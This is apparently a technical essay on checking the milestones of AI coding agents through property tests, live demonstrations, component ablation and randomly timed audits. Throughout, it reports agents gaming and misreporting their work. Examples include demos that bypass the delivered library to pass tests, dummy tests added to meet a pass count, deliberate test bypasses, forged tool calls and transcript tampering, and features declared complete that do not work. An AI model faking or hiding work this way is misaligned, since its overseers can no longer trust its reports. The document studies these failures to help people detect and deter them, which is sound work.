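Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found this flaw in property tests for an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of the oval that an aircraft flies while waiting to land. It allowed an error of 6%, but it calculated the expected width from the aircraft's actual speed. A bug that lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots made the oval 24% too narrow, and the test still passed because the expected width had shrunk by the same proportion.

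Canedo then took the expected speed from published aviation rules and changed nothing else. The tests killed 21 of 46 mutants, up from 13. The same three tests killed all eight additional mutants, so the gain amounts to one kind of fault counted several times. In a second experiment, Canedo made a previously sound test read its expected value from the code under test, and kills fell from 18 to 14 out of 19. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the source of the expected value caused the difference.

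### How many mutants property tests kill

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, ran mutation tests on 40 projects and found that the average property test kills about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. But unit tests killed more in total. According to figures Canedo quotes from the study, the two kinds together killed 1,610 mutants, of which unit tests killed 1,365 and property tests 467. That leaves 245, or 15%, that only property tests killed.

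Canedo's own result is less favourable. Across four modules and 366 mutants, the property tests killed only 3 that the hand-written tests missed, and missed 64 that the hand-written tests killed. Per test, the property tests still killed 6 to 33 times as many mutants, but that ratio overstates their advantage because each one tries many inputs and a large unit suite contains many tests that barely touch the module. The study also covers only one system, which has 3,819 hand-written tests. An agent's milestone will rarely have that many, so property tests may add more there.

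Ravi and Coblenz also found that 76% of the mutants killed by property tests were killed within the first 20 inputs. Most faults that these tests can catch therefore take few inputs to find, so improving the property will usually help more than running the test longer.

### Can language models write the tests?

Early results were poor. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) evaluated GPT-4 and other models of the time on 40 library functions. In the best configuration, only about 42% of the generated tests ran without error and passed.

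In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) instead used an agent that could run and correct its tests. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent read Python modules, looked for properties claimed in the code or documentation, and tested them. When a test failed, the agent decided whether it had found a bug or written a bad test. It produced 984 bug reports on 933 modules from 100 packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of the reports, judged 28 (56%) valid, and considered 16 worth sending to the maintainers.

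One valid report concerned a function that splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested whether the chunks recombined into the original and found that the function kept returning the first chunk. An example test with a dictionary small enough to fit in one chunk would have missed the bug.

Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $5.56 per report and $9.93 per valid bug. The second figure is probably too low, because they drew the 50 reports they reviewed from the 80% that a model had scored highest. If the other 20% contained no valid bugs, the cost per valid bug would be about $12.40. Validity was also hard to judge, and the two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases.

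Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that serve language models. From tests of 742 features, they filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest are still pending. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left 65 new ones.

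Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The rest were wrong results, which a fuzzer looking for crashes would miss. To test cronie, a job scheduler, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual and compared the program with it. The comparison showed that a job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, also appeared in the schedule for midnight on Monday. But one specialised fuzzer found 23 compiler crashes, while the agent found 4 different ones.

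The low rejection rate is weak evidence about how often a checkpoint would raise false alarms, because a model filtered the failures and a researcher read every report before filing it. In a sample of 30 unfiltered failures from a related run, only 9 were real bugs, so a gate that rejected work after every failure would have been wrong most of the time. The tested programs were mature and had relatively few bugs left, so a larger share of failures should be real in a half-finished milestone. Someone still has to compare each failure with the specification.

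In one session from the same study, the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. A builder that writes its own property tests can hide a fault this way, even unintentionally. The reviewer should control the input generator, or at least get a list of the inputs that the builder excluded.

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared property-based tests with example-based tests in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 short Python problems whose published solutions had bugs in unusual cases. Each kind caught 11 of the bugs, including nine that both caught, so together they caught 13.

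The property tests missed bugs mostly because of the choice of inputs. One function gave wrong answers for zero and negative numbers, but the tests generated only numbers from 1 upwards. Property tests also caught a problem that the example tests missed, in a Fibonacci function that became too slow for large inputs. The example tests stopped at 35, while the generator went up to 100 and caused a timeout. The property required only that the result not be negative, which a function that always returns zero would satisfy.

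Sixteen problems are too few to show that either kind of test is better. The researchers also removed faulty tests before counting (7 of 146 property tests and 48 of 468 example tests), so both kinds would have raised some false alarms at a real checkpoint.

### What it costs, and where it doesn't fit

Property-based tests are usually short. In *Property-based testing in Python*, de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026) found a median length of 14 lines across 367 tests from open-source projects. Most of the effort goes into deciding what must always be true. Claessen and Hughes thought getting the specification right in one of their case studies might have taken more work than writing the program. An agent can now do much of the drafting, at about $2.20 per feature in one experiment by Naziri and colleagues, but the reviewer still has to check the properties.

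Generators are harder to write when the parts of an input depend on one another. A random string is almost never a valid C program, and a random start date falls after a random end date about half the time. Some behaviour is also hard to observe. Cronie doesn't report whether it read a line as a setting or as a job, so one of the agent's tests first wrote 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and checked whether the next line caused an error.

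Some features have no complete property simpler than the feature itself. A property that fully checked a tax calculation would have to implement the tax code again, and might repeat the same misreading of it. Worked examples from the tax authority are a better check, along with partial properties, such as that tax is never negative where the law allows no refunds.

Visual design is even harder to test this way. A generator can vary the window size and the length of the text, and a test can check that buttons stay on the screen and labels don't overlap. A blank page passes both checks. Another rule can require the buttons to be there, but someone still has to look at the page to judge whether the layout makes sense.

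## Demonstrations of working functionality

In a demonstration, someone other than the builder watches the delivered product run on a task that a user would do. The observer can be a person or a second agent. A reviewer who already has to look at a page to judge its layout may as well use it too. For the document service, a reviewer might sign in as Alice, write a document and share it with Carol, then sign in as Carol and read it.

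A recording is weaker evidence. It shows that some version of the product once did something, but the viewer can't tell how many attempts came before it or try anything else. Replit's coding agent opens the apps it builds in a live browser, clicks through them and leaves a recording, according to Replit's *App Testing* page. This testing is useful, and the agent fixes some of the faults it finds, but the agent that built the app also chose what to test. A live session that follows the builder's script has the same weakness, because the builder can prepare that one path, much as it could prepare for a visible test.

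A test report doesn't show anybody using the product. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent that wrote 154 tests for an app without covering its core flow, the steps users mainly came to perform.

### Interfaces with nothing behind them

The engineer at Anthropic asked a single agent, without an evaluator, to build a program for making video games. The program opened normally and the characters appeared on screen, but nothing responded to the controls. The connection between the characters' definitions and the code that ran the game was broken, and the interface gave no sign of this. In the music program with the silent record button, users also couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required it.

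*Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026) lists faults that are harder to notice. A component passes its tests, but no page of the app displays it. A page looks right, but its buttons do nothing because the code that should activate them failed. A form submits normally, but the program behind it reads a field that somebody has renamed and saves the wrong information. The last fault doesn't show on the screen, so the reviewer has to open the saved record.

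Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes agents that joined a project late, saw that earlier agents had made progress and declared the job done. To prevent this, the first agent turned the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked "failing", with steps for checking each one. To check the "new chat" button, for example, an agent clicks it and looks for a new conversation in the sidebar. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises the same work, adds that Claude had marked features complete after testing parts of the code or sending requests straight to the server, even though the features didn't work for a user. Anthropic's engineers then gave Claude a browser to operate. The agent that built the features still checked its own work, but an independent reviewer could also pick tasks from a list like this.

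### What a demonstration is supposed to prove

A reviewer who sees Carol open the shared document will probably draw three conclusions, any of which can be wrong: that sharing exists, that the delivered product contains it, and that it works for other people and documents.

The screen may display a result that the program never produced. A share button could show "Carol can now read this document" and store nothing. A reviewer can expose this by signing in as Carol in a separate browser. The separate browser is needed because a page can keep information in the original browser without sending it to the service.

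The function may also exist outside the deliverable. For example, the demonstration might depend on a helper program that runs on the builder's machine and isn't delivered. Or the milestone might call for a reusable component, but the builder might have implemented the function in the small application written to demonstrate that component.

Even a function that has been delivered may work only for the case shown. For example, if a system is supposed to refuse all strangers but refuses only Bob, a reviewer who tests it only with Bob won't notice the flaw.

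### A working table with an unused library

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied what happens when tests reach the deliverable through a demo application. They asked coding agents to rebuild a data table, whose rows users can sort and select, as a library of reusable parts in the Angular framework. The original belongs to Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface parts written with a different framework, React. About 5,800 lines of working React code served as the specification, which left little room for misunderstanding.

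Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. The researchers scored them with 222 browser tests, each covering one behaviour, such as moving the sort arrow when a user clicks another column. A library of interface parts does nothing until a page uses it, so the tests ran against a demo application that was supposed to call the library. The original React table passes all 222.

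Two agents each did the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other two, the tests were visible, meaning that the agent could run them and see their names and results, but not their code. Only one of these two conditions included instructions warning the agent not to treat the tests as the goal.

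| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs where the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without access, the agents wrote real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They relied on their own unit tests, which didn't exercise the table as a user would. One agent considered trying the table in a browser but decided the unit tests were enough.

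With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221 of them. The other run passed 161 and never ran the tests. Ma and colleagues then examined four features of each delivery: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs, the demo handled at least one of these features itself instead of calling the library. Of the 20 features handled this way, 12 had a complete version in the library that the demo never used, and the other 8 had no working version there.

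A customer who installed one of these libraries in another application might therefore get a table that can't sort, or sorting code that no browser test had run. In either case the high score reflects faked work, since the tests were supposed to indicate that the agent had built a reusable library. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent announced a finished component library that contained only code for displaying the table. Early in that run, it had written that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In another run, the agent put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines and built no library.

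All the agents had instructions to write reusable parts instead of one large demo. The problem appeared in two of six runs with the extra warning and five of six without it, so the warning may have helped. But the two sets of instructions differed in other ways, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance in so few runs. Claude did best with both access and the warning. It passed every test in all three runs, and its demo used the library throughout.

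However, Claude's runs with access took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 without it. They also left out work that the tests didn't measure. All three of Claude's runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and at least ten files of unit tests, while none of its six runs with access included either.

The study is too small to show how common the problem is. Even if the runs were independent samples of ordinary work, seven out of 12 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 85%. But the runs all come from one task and two models that are now several releases old.

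The comparison with the runs without access is also weaker than it appears in the table. The agents in those runs delivered no demo that the tests could operate, so they had nowhere to put duplicate behaviour. The researchers wrote the missing demos themselves. One demo at first supplied navigation that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered the score from 170 to 148. Another library had no code of its own for arrow-key navigation, yet the audit still counted that part as sound. The study does establish that a delivery can produce a nearly perfect demonstration while lacking what the customer ordered.

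### Emptying the component and trying again

Ma and colleagues confirmed their reading of the code with no-op ablation. A no-op is an instruction that does nothing, and ablation means removing a part to find out what depends on it. The procedure takes three steps:

1. Run the demonstration and note what works.
2. Empty the methods of the component that the milestone was supposed to deliver, keeping their names and inputs so that the program still starts.
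3. Run the same demonstration again.

If a demonstration depends on a component, emptying that component's code should make something stop working. In one GPT-5.5 run and one Claude run, the demo had passed all 29 resizing tests. After the researchers emptied GPT-5.5's resizing code, all 29 still passed because the demo used its own copy. The same change to Claude's library made 12 fail. Across the study, emptying the 12 unused components changed no results, while emptying three components that the demos used made 12, 15 and 7 tests fail.

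Emptying the component in effect creates one large mutant, which tests whether anything uses the code. This requires editing the component and running the demonstration one extra time. In a December 2025 post, the developer Simon Willison similarly recommends that the test included with a change should fail if someone reverts the change.

If emptying a component doesn't change the result, the component may still be in use, because the demonstration may never have reached the feature. The reviewer should therefore empty something whose effect was visible in the first run. A failure proves only that the demonstration depends on the component, not that the component is correct. Emptying code that resizes every column to slightly the wrong width will also cause failures.

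What the reviewer replaces the permission checker with also matters. Suppose the document service never uses the checker and refuses Bob because of a special rule in the code that answers requests. If the reviewer changes the checker to allow everyone and Bob still can't get in, something else must be refusing him. But if the replacement refuses everyone, Bob will be refused whether or not the service uses the checker. The reviewer should then test Alice, who will lose access to her own document if the service does use it.

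A builder who expects the reviewer to empty the library could make the demo call it, stop if it gets no answer, and otherwise ignore the answer and use its own copy. Changing the library's behaviour is a harder check to evade. For example, the reviewer could make the library sort in reverse and see whether the rows on the screen reverse too.

A reviewer can't empty a component that is missing altogether, so they should start from the parts that the specification names and find each one in the delivery. Another option is to write a new application that uses only the delivered library. The demos that Ma and colleagues wrote to do this were between 1,240 and 3,392 lines long. Such an application can easily supply missing behaviour by accident, as the corrected score shows.

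### Letting an agent operate the product

Watching every demonstration is tiring. In *Babysitting the Agent* (2026), Meiklejohn describes clicking through every new feature to find what doesn't work, after two months of building an app with Claude. Agents can now do some of this checking, and several groups have built judges that operate a program before scoring it.

The Qwen Team needed such a judge to train models to build web pages. *The Verification Horizon* describes a first version that read the source code and looked at fixed screenshots, using a checklist that averaged 26 items. On 671 tasks it ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. Errors on single pages can cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a checkpoint has to judge one delivery, so the lower figures are more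 relevant. Fixed screenshots also can't show what happens after a click, which is hard to predict reliably from the code.

The team's interactive judge works in three stages. A planner reads the checklist and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. A program carries out the actions in a live browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages. A judging model then scores the recording and the source code against the checklist. Planning every action in advance takes less computation than choosing each one after seeing the last result, but the planner can't react if the page behaves unexpectedly.

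To test the judge's use in training, the team generated four solutions per task, kept those the judge selected, and trained a model further on them. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1,509 to 1,545, which means it would win about 55% of comparisons with its earlier version. When the team repeated parts of the process with two other models, their ratings varied by up to 30 points, so the automated gain is modest. The gains are measured against the model before this training, so they don't show how much better the interactive judge is than one that reads code.

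The evidence on gaming is a direct comparison of the judges, based on training curves for one family of models. When the static judges provided the reward, models learned to write increasingly long styling and script code, which raised their scores without a matching improvement in the pages. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores ended higher. The judging model still sees the source code, so padding could still influence it, but padding can't make a broken button work in the recording.

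An automated observer can also miss features that work. When the Qwen Team gave the planner the checklist as an additional guide, both models it tested gained about 15 rating points, probably because the planner then tried features it had overlooked. *RefCraft* (2026), a benchmark for building web pages from visual references, gives a page 900 milliseconds to respond to a control, so a correct but slow page might fail.

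Two features of *RefCraft* are worth copying at a checkpoint. The evaluator collects its own evidence from the final page, and the judge of the page's appearance sees neither the code nor who built it. Before giving a rating, this judge must also write down what the page should do, what it did and how the two differ. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026) hides the list of actions from the model that writes the page. If one action fails, the rest are skipped, just as a user who can't sign in never reaches the later screens. After a repair, the reviewer has to repeat the whole demonstration, because the first failure may have hidden others.

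Fixed scripts can also reject working features because of their labels. A script that looks for a "Share" button will fail whether the agent left the feature out or labeled the button "Invite". In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), the user approves a set of acceptance tests, and a testing agent then works out the actions from the page in front of it.

Agents still need supervision in this role. The engineer at Anthropic watched an evaluator find real problems, persuade itself that they were minor and approve the work. It also tended to try only the obvious cases. Several rounds of revised instructions improved it but didn't completely fix either problem. Evaluators at Qwen sometimes repaired the builder's code before assessing it, or ran the builder's tests instead of their own. Giving the evaluator a copy that it can't edit prevents the repairs. Engineers at Slack ran more than 200 automated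 tests in which an agent operated the product, and found that such tests can be highly reliable. Each test cost $15 to $30 and took over ten minutes. At those prices, one run for each of the document service's ten milestones would cost between $150 and $300.

### Rules for a sound demonstration

These failures suggest five rules, which the document service can illustrate:

1. Install the delivered version on a clean machine, following only the delivered instructions. This exposes missing files and helper programs that exist only on the builder's computer.
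2. Let the reviewer choose the inputs after the builder hands in the work. Dave, a new user with an unusual document title, is a better choice than Alice or Bob.
3. Save something, restart the service and look for it again. A document that existed only in memory will be gone. The reviewer should also open the stored record, in case the screen shows one thing and the service saved another.
4. Include one action that should fail. A service that lets everybody read everything will pass any demonstration of successful sharing, but not one in which Dave tries to open a document that nobody shared with him.
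5. Empty one component that the milestone names, and repeat the part of the demonstration that should depend on it.

Together these rules make it hard to pass without a working, connected implementation of at least the ordinary case. Restarting exposes a mock-up, and introducing Dave exposes the special rule for Bob. Neither test catches a duplicate hidden in the demo, so the ablation is worth doing too.

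The rules can also produce false alarms. An installation may fail because the reviewer's machine lacks something the specification let the builder assume. Losing data in a restart isn't a fault if the specification calls for temporary documents. Some good designs keep a second copy of a safeguard, so emptying one copy has no visible effect. The reviewer should find out which code took over before calling the component unused.

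### What demonstrations miss

A demonstration is a poor way to find security faults because the person running it uses the product mostly as intended. A service might block an unauthorized user from a document's page but still send the file if the user edits the address of a download link. A reviewer can try one or two such attacks, far fewer than the thousands an attacker has time to try.

Demonstrations can miss rare inputs for a similar reason. A reviewer can pick a few awkward cases, but property-based tests cover far more for the same effort. *WebCompass* (2026), another benchmark for web pages, concludes that operating a browser is an inefficient way to check complicated internal states. Its judge therefore also writes small programs that inspect the page directly.

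An observer can also judge only what it can perceive. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator at Anthropic could check the music program's controls but was little help in judging the music.

A demonstration also doesn't show how hard the code will be to change. The GPT-5.5 run that put everything into one 1,758-line file passed 221 of the 222 tests. A user of the table would have noticed almost nothing wrong, but a developer who wanted to reuse its sorting in another application would have had to extract that code from the demo.

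## Random deep audits of single milestones

A reviewer who can't watch every demonstration or read every file can still examine one milestone thoroughly. Every milestone gets a routine check, such as a run of the held-out tests, and the reviewer then picks one or a few at random for a deep audit. For the document service, each deep audit might take ten hours. The auditor installs the milestone on a clean machine, reads the code that controls access and deletion, and writes new tests from the specification. The auditor also removes the code inside the main components to see what depends on them, and compares the builder's report with the record of its actions.

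The reviewer should randomly choose which milestone to audit after the builder hands in the work, so that the builder can't tell which one to do properly. The reviewer should freeze the delivered version before choosing, because otherwise the builder could repair the milestone after learning of the audit. The record of the builder's actions also needs protection. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation of a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation found that at least 20% of the agents involved showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained forged tool calls. The paper's own experiments kept the record of every action outside the environment the agents worked in.

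Random audits can catch faked work, discourage it, or measure how common it is. These purposes call for different numbers of audits and different ways of choosing milestones.

### One long audit or ten short reviews

Suppose the builder has faked three of ten milestones and the reviewer has ten hours. The reviewer can spend all ten hours on one milestone or one hour on each.

| Plan | Chance of recognising a fake on examining it | Chance of finding at least one of the three |
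|---|---|---|
| One ten-hour audit | 90% | 27% |
| Ten one-hour reviews | 2% | 6% |
| Ten one-hour reviews | 10% | 27% |
| Ten one-hour reviews | 30% | 66% |

The long audit has a 0.3 chance of landing on a fake and a 0.9 chance of detecting it if it does, so it catches a fake 27% of the time. The short reviews cover all three fakes with a 10% chance of detecting each, so they catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.9³, which is also about 27%.

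The choice therefore depends on how quickly the chance of detection rises with review time. If *h*(*t*) is the chance of recognising a fake in *t* hours, ten one-hour reviews catch more fakes on average than one ten-hour review whenever *h*(1) is greater than *h*(10)/10. A stub marked TODO takes minutes to find, which favours short reviews. A permission checker that nothing calls can take longer, because the reviewer may need most of the first hour to get the service running. A good routine check also removes the easy cases, so the remaining fakes tend to be the ones a short review misses.

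Which plan works better also depends on how many milestones the builder faked. If a short review detects a fake 10% of the time and a long audit 90%, the two plans are about equally likely to find a fake when three of the ten milestones are faked. If all ten are faked, the long audit finds one 90% of the time and the short reviews 65%.

Either way, a single audit will probably miss all three fakes. Two deep audits raise the chance of finding at least one to 49%, and three raise it to 65% but take 30 hours. A team with time for only one or two audits per project has to get most of their value from deterrence, or from what it learns from the results over many projects.

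### When the threat is enough

Let *g* be what the builder gains by faking a milestone, *p* the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that the audit detects the fake, and *L* what the builder loses if it does. Faking pays if

*g* > *p* · *d* · *L*.

Suppose faking a milestone saves four hours, audits detect 90% of fakes, and getting caught means losing 40 hours. The threshold for *p* is then 4/(0.9 × 40), or about 11%. Auditing one milestone in ten is slightly below that, with an expected loss from faking of 3.6 hours. Auditing two in ten raises the expected loss to 7.2 hours, well above the four hours saved.

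Audits that sometimes fail honest work deter faking less, because honest builders then risk the penalty too. If audits fail a share *a* of honest work, *d* in the formula becomes *d* − *a*. At *a* = 0.1, the threshold in the example rises to 12.5%.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives a similar condition for loan applicants. In its example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses a further 2 if the lender catches the lie. If the chance of detection is 5%, lying has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. Above 20%, lying costs more than the credential, so the applicant earns the credential instead. At 40%, for example, the expected cost of lying is 1.0.

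*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the size of *g* for coding agents. It ran 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 long tasks, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another language. A judging model examined the full record of all 1,300 runs. The agent tried some kind of exploit in 13.8% of runs, and in 10.2% it delivered work containing a deliberate bypass of the tests. No bypass earned a pass. The attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

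Faking thus saved 55% to 95% of the effort of honest work. If the penalty for getting caught is equivalent to ten times the effort of doing the milestone honestly, and *d* is 0.9, deterring faking requires an audit rate of 6% to 11%. But if the only penalty is having to do the milestone after all, the required rate is 61% when faking saves 55% of the effort, and when it saves 95%, even auditing every milestone isn't enough. The same problem arises with drivers in Lazear's model when the fine is too small.

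These savings reflect the effort spent on attempts, and all the bypasses and most of the honest runs failed. An exploit that could pass both the routine check and a deep audit would take more work to build, so making faking harder is another way to deter it. Desai and colleagues describe their automatic cheating checks as a way to make obvious shortcuts take at least as much effort as the intended work, which lowers *g* without a penalty.

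### Does an agent respond to the threat?

The formula assumes that the builder knows the audit rate, cares about the loss and compares the two, but a coding agent may do none of these.

An agent knows about the audits only if somebody tells it, and telling it may not change its behaviour much. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers told agents making market decisions that someone would monitor their behaviour, their reasoning or both. Collusion generally became less severe, but only marginally. In one condition, where the prompt encouraged collusion only implicitly, agents that expected someone to monitor their reasoning colluded more.

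Some agents do consider detection, however. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, which used 20 small coding tasks, the agents that cheated almost always recognised the conflict in their reasoning, and a third considered whether they would be caught. One agent in SWE-Marathon noted that its plan broke the rules, called it a loophole and added, "Thankfully, it's automated grading." It's hard to know whether the prospect of a human audit would have stopped it, since such remarks may have little influence on what an agent does next.

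*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* gives a theoretical reason to expect audits to have some effect even when the agent doesn't know how often they happen. Not knowing whether a task is real or a test may lead a badly motivated AI system either to reveal itself or to behave well. This still assumes that the outcome matters to the system.

As with hidden tests, a deployed agent usually loses nothing by failing, and its next session may start with no memory of the last one. The agents in SWE-Marathon kept attempting exploits that gained them nothing, and no failure carried over to the next run. In training, by contrast, a penalty can be defined as an update that makes a behaviour less likely. This definition follows the usage in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which calls a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal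 makes that behaviour more likely.

One study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a programming system where one agent wrote solutions, another checked them, and a separate procedure kept adjusting the rewards of both. The system produced up to 52% fewer hallucinated solutions than the best baseline. This suggests checking can change how a builder behaves when the results feed back into training. Most teams that use coding agents can't train them, but they can pass audit findings to the developer or switch to another model.

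An agent can also fake work to pass a task it thinks it can't complete, rather than to save effort. In one SWE-Marathon run, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded after about 25 steps that the Kubernetes task was infeasible and started planning a bypass. After the grader restored the original tests, the agent's build script emptied them and added 3,005 dummy tests, enough to meet the task's minimum of 3,000 passes. Integrity checks caught the attempt. If the agent was right about the task, it would have failed without faking, so it had a reason to fake regardless of how much effort that saved. A checkpoint can reduce this temptation by accepting an honest report of partial work and penalizing only gaps that the builder conceals.

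### Keeping the draw unpredictable

*When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies random oversight of agents that can hide what they do. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) summarises that paper's condition for deterrence as follows: random oversight deters a utility-maximising agent only if the agent can't learn about the oversight before it acts. If an agent can find out that nobody will audit a piece of work, the average audit rate doesn't matter for that piece.

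Making the random draw after hand-in meets this condition for a single milestone, but over a sequence of milestones the builder can still work out which ones will be audited. Suppose the contract promises exactly one audit in ten milestones, and the reviewer audits the third as soon as it arrives. The builder then knows that the remaining seven won't be audited. If the first nine pass without an audit, the builder knows that the tenth will be audited.

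Independent draws solve this. After each milestone arrives, the reviewer makes a random draw with a 10% chance of triggering an audit, whatever happened before. The drawback is that 35% of ten-milestone projects will get no audit. At a 20% rate, that figure falls to 11%.

Drawing from all ten milestones at the end of the project also guarantees an audit and prevents the builder from predicting which milestone will be checked. But by then later milestones may depend on faked work, and Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that code built on an undetected mistake fails much more often. Independent draws are therefore usually better, with an extra draw at the end if no milestone has been audited.

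### Why heavier penalties can mean fewer audits

Only the product of *p*, *d* and *L* affects the builder's choice, so a team could audit less and punish more if audits are expensive. This can fail when the auditor decides case by case whether an audit is worth the effort.

In an inspection game, one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to check. Agarwal and colleagues analyse such a game between a solver and an auditor. For a checkpoint whose audits are always accurate, the game needs only two more quantities: *c*, the cost of an audit, and *R*, the value to the auditor of catching a violation.

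1. The builder is indifferent between faking and honest work when *p* · *L* = *g*, so the audit rate settles at *g*/*L*.
2. The auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when *q* · *R* = *c*, where *q* is the share of milestones that the builder fakes. That share settles at *c*/*R*.

If *g* is 4 hours, *L* is 40, *c* is 10 and *R* is 40, the auditor checks 10% of milestones and the builder fakes 25%. Doubling the penalty *L* to 80 hours halves the audit rate to 5%, but the builder still fakes 25%. The heavier penalty makes faking less attractive at first, so audits seem less worthwhile. The auditor then cuts back until faking is as attractive as before. In this game, faking falls if audits take less effort or the auditor gets more credit for a catch.

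Two players may not settle at these rates, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the balance point is generally unstable. A real team might go through a cycle in which the manager stops auditing after a run of clean audits and the builder later starts cutting corners.

The result changes if the auditor commits to a rate in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an organisation that announces its audit policy before people report their circumstances. Raising the penalty or lowering the cost of audits can then only help the organisation and social welfare. For a checkpoint, this means fixing the audit rate when the project starts, using a script to select milestones at random at that rate, and auditing every milestone selected, even if earlier audits found no problems.

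Penalties have limits even with a fixed audit rate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organisation that bears no harm from false accusations will prefer severe penalties with little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties with more checking. They also find the best uniform audit rate typically leaves some gaming. Builders differ in what they stand to lose, and deterring the last few may cost more than their faking does.

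### Audited roads in Indonesia

The best field evidence on whether people respond to audits comes from Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. The programme already had something like checkpoints. It paid villages in instalments of 40%, 40% and 20%, and before each of the last two, the building team had to explain its spending to an open village meeting and get the meeting's approval.

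A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told 283 randomly chosen villages that they would certainly be audited, and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Independent engineers later dug samples from every road, priced the materials and asked workers about wages. They compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village claimed to have spent.

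On average, about 24% of the money was missing. The promise of an audit reduced that by about eight percentage points. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so the effect came largely from the expectation of an audit. Auditors had visited one village in each audited subdistrict during construction, partly to show that the threat was real. Those villages were then told to expect another audit at the end, so an early audit didn't make it safe to take money later.

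Yet almost 20% of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Since *p* was close to 1, the formula implies that *d* · *L* was too small. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and wouldn't have proved theft, and prosecutions were rare. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to favouritism that the audits didn't stop. A coding team whose audits always examine the same things could see a similar shift, so auditors should vary what they examine.

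Strengthening the village meetings did less. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance by about 40% but had no measurable effect on total missing spending. Olken found that the extra scrutiny reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials, which made up most of the budget.

The experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty, so it can't show whether 10% or 20% would have been enough. It also studied people with reputations in small communities. It therefore supports auditing human contractors, but provides little evidence about language models, which have no such reputations.

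### What clean audits prove

Audits also give an estimate of how often a builder fakes work, which is useful even if they don't change the builder's behavior. The arithmetic is the same as for random test inputs. If audits catch every fake and *n* random audits find none, then at most about 3/*n* of milestones are faked, with 95% confidence. If audits catch only a share *d* of fakes, the limit is about 3/(*nd*). The table gives the exact values.

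| Clean audits | Limit if audits miss nothing | Limit if they detect 90% | Limit if they detect 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 29% | 52% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.6% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Clean audits prove very little within one small project. Suppose a project has ten milestones and an audit always catches a fake. If nine milestones are faked, a single random audit still has a 10% chance of picking the sound one, so one clean result rules out, at 95% confidence, only the case where all ten are faked. Clean audits of five different milestones rule out four or more fakes at the same confidence level.

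Useful estimates therefore need results from many comparable projects. In SWE-Marathon, 26% of GPT-5.5's runs delivered a bypass, compared with 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The rates also varied by task, and only half of the 20 tasks had any delivered bypass. Thirty clean audits of one model are weak evidence about its replacement, or about the same model on a very different kind of work.

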